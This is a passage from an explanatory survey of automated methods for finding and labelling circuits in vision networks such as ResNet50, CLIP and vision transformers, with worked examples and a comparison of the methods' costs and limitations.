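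The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the loss of accuracy. When the researchers blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it became about equally likely to choose any of the labels that contain "loafer". The network still recognized the loafer but no longer recognized the car, as expected if the circuit carried the car concept and little else.

The poor result for large weights is weak evidence against tracing by hand. Olah and colleagues used weights to find the inputs of a neuron whose function they already knew, whereas a neuron whose weights are large overall may have nothing to do with cars.

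Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, which can be fooled by writing in a picture. On photographs of traffic lights with the opposite colour written over them, CLIP named the correct colour only 3% of the time. The researchers used 50 images to find a circuit that reads text. Removing it deleted 6% of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy to 87%. They considered the fixed number of neurons per layer the method's main limitation, since a real circuit need not have the same number in every layer.

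### Many circuits from one photograph

A photograph of a scoreboard also contains sky, flags and perhaps a clock. Cross-Layer Attribution would return one circuit for all of it. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, wanted a separate circuit for each concept. Their method works forward from neurons that the photograph excites unusually strongly:

1. Select as roots all neurons whose activation on this photograph ranks in the top 1% across the dataset.
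2. Set one root to zero and record how much each neuron in the next layer falls. Count any rise as zero, and divide the falls by their total. This gives the sensitivity scores.
3. Keep the neurons with exceptionally high scores, using a statistical rule for the upper tail of a distribution.
4. Of these, keep only neurons that share enough of their top photographs with the root. The threshold is the average overlap for the layer.
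5. Treat each surviving neuron as a new source, and repeat until no connections pass both tests.
6. Do the same for every other root.

Suppose silencing a root lowers the activations of three neurons by 6, 3 and 1, giving them sensitivity scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two pass the sensitivity threshold. The first shares 40% of the root's top photographs and the second shares 5%. If the average overlap is 20%, only the first joins the circuit.

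The scoreboard produced 17 circuits in ResNet50. A circuit from a photograph of a peacock began with blue tones and narrowed to blue scales, then to blue patterns on decorated objects. To check that the circuits mattered, Kwon and colleagues removed them for 100 photographs and measured the logit, the score a category receives before the network turns its scores into probabilities. In ResNet50, the average logit fell from 17.17 to 6.41. It fell only to 15.66 when they removed the same number of neurons at random, and to 16.12 when they chose the neurons from outside the circuits.

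That comparison is a little too easy, because the roots are among the neurons that the photograph excites most. Removing the same number of highly active neurons would be a stricter test, and Rajaram and colleagues did include that comparison. In another test, Kwon and colleagues removed and restored connections in order of importance, and the older method had slightly steeper curves than theirs. The advantage of their method is that it separates the concepts. In a survey of 33 people, 70% thought its circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those of another method, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate.

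The circuits can also help diagnose mistakes. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Either silencing a circuit whose neurons responded to soccer balls or amplifying one whose neurons responded to black objects raised the score for the correct answer.

The method can find only some kinds of circuit because it requires neurons to share top photographs. It suits features that become more specific from layer to layer, such as blue tones turning into blue scales. But an early line detector and a circle detector built from it may have almost no top photographs in common. The method would then discard their connection, even though such connections explain how a network makes new features from simpler ones.

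### What counts as a connection in a transformer

The hand-traced circuits consist of neurons in adjacent layers joined by fixed grids of weights. A vision transformer has neither the grids nor the restriction to adjacent layers. Its attention heads move information between patches of the image, and each computes something like this:

```
output at patch p = Σ_q A(p, q) · V · r(q)
```

Here r(q) describes patch *q*, and V is a fixed matrix of weights. A(p, q) is how much information patch *p* receives from patch *q*, which the head recalculates for every image. Each weight in a convolution always applies to the same relative position, such as two places to the left, so a researcher can draw the weights as a map. A head has no such map, because it may take information from a neighbouring patch in one photograph and a distant patch in the next.

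Residual connections also let any part of the network directly influence any later part. In a transformer, the parts that add to the running total are the attention heads and the MLP blocks, which are groups of ordinary neurons applied to each patch separately.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treat whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes of a circuit. An edge is one node's contribution to another node's input. Because these contributions are added together, a program can change what one node receives from another without changing any other node's input.

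The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of heads. Żukowska and colleagues reduced the number of edges by letting all the heads in a layer share one input node. ViT-B, one of their networks, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. With shared inputs, it has 2,041 possible edges of the kinds they allow, compared with 11,611 if every head had its own input.

#### Searching by substitution

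Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to images. ACDC compares two versions of a text that differ in a few words, but a photograph has no word to swap. Vi-CD uses copies of the photographs in which software has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background:

1. Take 128 photographs of one category that the network classifies correctly, along with the edited copies.
2. Run both sets and store what every node adds to the total.
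3. Replace the contribution along one edge with its value from the edited copy.
4. If the score for the correct category barely changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original and keep the edge in the circuit.
5. Repeat for the other edges, then measure accuracy with only the surviving edges carrying their original values.

Suppose a receiver gets input from three nodes, simplified here to single invented numbers:

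| Sender | Original photograph | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, responds to the object | +5 | +1 |
| B, responds to the background | +2 | +2 |
| C, inhibits in response to the object | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

If only the edge from A is in the circuit, the receiver gets 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. B still supplies its full 2 because the background is the same in both versions. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design so that the circuits would describe how the network processes objects. However, a circuit can look sufficient while background evidence still arrives through edges outside it. For example, if a network recognizes huskies partly by snow, it would still get all the evidence from the snow, even if the circuit left out the edges that carry it.

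On ViT-B, the circuits recovered nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 by the count above. They had roughly a tenth as many edges as equally accurate circuits from the best competing method, EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each replacement from derivatives instead of carrying it out. A version of EAP-IG that needs less computation did little better than removing edges at random. Repeated searches for the same category gave circuits that shared 60% to 80% of their edges, so the program, like those for language models, finds one of several workable circuits.

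The team also searched for circuits that carry misleading text through OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP. It then subtracted the effect of text from the nodes that send information along the circuits' edges. With large lettering, the network then gave the written answer on 2.8% of images, down from 39.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, but in the test with text around the border it fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

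In another experiment, the researchers used circuits for weapons to make OpenCLIP less likely to match harmless pictures with captions containing dangerous words. The error rate fell from 11.7% to about 5%. The same intervention on random edges lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

### Inhibition and cancelling paths

The dog-head circuit and the curve detectors both rely on inhibition, which several automatic methods discard. Granular Concept Circuits count a rise in the next neuron as zero. Cross-Layer Attribution's formula, as it stands, gives an inhibiting neuron a negative score, so a search for the highest scores won't select it. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) draws a circuit for a single photograph by multiplying the size of each kernel by the activation of its source. This keeps inhibiting kernels but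 doesn't show that they inhibit. Hamblin and colleagues also rank kernels by absolute values, but their diagrams colour each connection by its sign.

Even a method that keeps signs can miss paths that cancel. If a neuron raises an output by 4 along one path and lowers it by 4 along another, its net effect is zero and the neuron looks irrelevant. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score each whole path from input to output instead. Starting from a blank baseline, they strengthen the image gradually, multiply the derivatives along the path at each stage, and add up the results:

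```
C(path) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a_L) · (∂a_L/∂a_(L−1)) · ... · (∂a_1/∂x) · (dx/dα) dα
```

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image, and a_1 to a_L are the neurons along the path. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the difference between the output *y* for the image and the output for the baseline. Adding up the contributions of only the paths through one neuron gives that neuron's net contribution.

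A 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer and 784 input pixels has about 10²⁸ paths. The program, which Liu and colleagues ran on a laptop, avoids listing them all by calculating one upper limit for all the paths that share a beginning. It always extends the most promising beginning and stops once it has found the required number of complete paths that beat every remaining limit.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the team found a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for 3. Many of its 16,384 paths through the next two layers were strong, but the excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled. Selecting only parts with large net effects would have left this neuron out of the circuit, although a change to either the excitatory or the inhibitory paths could affect the answer. The team also reported coordinated excitation and inhibition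 between attention heads in a vision transformer. Its most detailed analyses concern the digit network and a three-layer model of a mouse's retina, both much smaller than InceptionV1.

### Grouping neurons without a target

All the methods so far need a neuron or some photographs. Graph clustering needs neither, as Hamblin and colleagues note in contrasting it with their own approach. It treats neurons as points and the sizes of weights as the strength of the links between them, then looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. A common score for a division into groups A and B is the normalized cut:

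```
ncut = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)
```

The cut is the total strength of the links between the groups. A group's volume is the total strength of the links attached to its neurons, with links inside the group counted twice. Suppose there are two groups, each with internal links of total strength 20, and the links between them have total strength 4. Each volume is 2 × 20 + 4 = 44, so the score is 4/44 + 4/44, or about 0.18. A random division into equal halves would cut about half the links, with a total strength of 22, and score about 1.

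Filan, Casper and colleagues applied this idea to trained networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They found that trained networks usually divide into groups more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, which suggests that networks may have parts that can be studied separately. But clustering doesn't show what a group does, and polysemantic neurons make the boundaries less meaningful because one neuron may belong to several groups. Researchers could interpret the division between colour and black and white in InceptionV1's early layers only because they already knew what the neurons on each side detected.

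### Programs that describe neurons

Naming neurons is a separate problem from finding circuits, and work on automating it began before most of the circuit programs. Kwon and colleagues list several methods for attaching a concept or description to a neuron, including NetDissect, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and FALCON. These labels can be useful even when they are not very precise. For example, Rajaram and colleagues mention an earlier defence against misleading text that used MILAN to find neurons that seemed to recognize text, then removed them all.

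A newer approach uses an agent that runs experiments to test its descriptions of neurons. MAIA, which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, equips a vision-language model with tools to retrieve the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron, generate and edit images, and measure the neuron's response. The model uses each result to revise its description and choose the next experiment.

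For 3b:379, such an agent might first guess "clock detector", then generate images of a square clock and a round plate. If the neuron did not respond to the clock but fired for the plate, the agent would have good reason to drop its first description. This automates much of what the Distill researchers did with drawings. It also shares a limitation with their work, since an agent tests only the alternatives it comes up with. The resulting description covers what excites the neuron but doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the response.

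### Cost, coverage and explanation

The programs differ in what they need from a person and in what they return:

| Method | What a person supplies | What comes back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing by hand | A neuron, and judgement at every step | A labelled diagram and an account of the computation | Up to months of a researcher's time |
| Hamblin and colleagues | A neuron and sample photographs | Kernels, back to the pixels | Derivatives for each photograph |
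| Rajaram and colleagues | 25 to 100 photographs of a concept | A fixed number of neurons per layer | Derivatives between adjacent layers |
| Kwon and colleagues | One photograph | A separate group of neurons for each root | One intervention for each source neuron |
| Żukowska and colleagues | 128 photographs and edited copies | Links between heads and MLP blocks | One intervention for each link |

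Carrying out the interventions takes a lot of computation. Testing 2,041 edges on 128 photographs means evaluating more than 260,000 images for one circuit. Methods that estimate effects from a single run can be much faster. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one such method is about 100 times faster than ACDC on language models. It also reports that the circuit ACDC finds for comparing years can change substantially when the contrasting example ends in "00" instead of "01". A person still makes a similar decision when choosing how to remove the object from a photograph.

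Automation has increased the number of circuits that can be found far more than it has improved their explanations. Hamblin's group could prune circuits for 896 neurons and Andrade's for 1,000 output units, while the Distill group spent months on ten curve detectors. Automation also reduces the suspicion that researchers included only the connections that made a good story. Hamblin and colleagues raised this concern about the hand-traced car circuit, asking what justified leaving out all the other inputs and how much of the neuron's behaviour the simplified version preserved. Their method measures how much behaviour is preserved.

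A list of important connections doesn't show what they compute. A person identified the magenta dot in Hamblin's 13-kernel circuit, and Kwon's group labeled its circuits by hand. The transformer circuits are even harder to interpret because each node is a whole head or block that may carry many features. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking next for the neurons inside a block that carry the information along each edge.

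Pruning 3b:379 would presumably return the early curve detectors that feed it, but someone would still have to look at the grids of weights and notice that the weights follow a curve.
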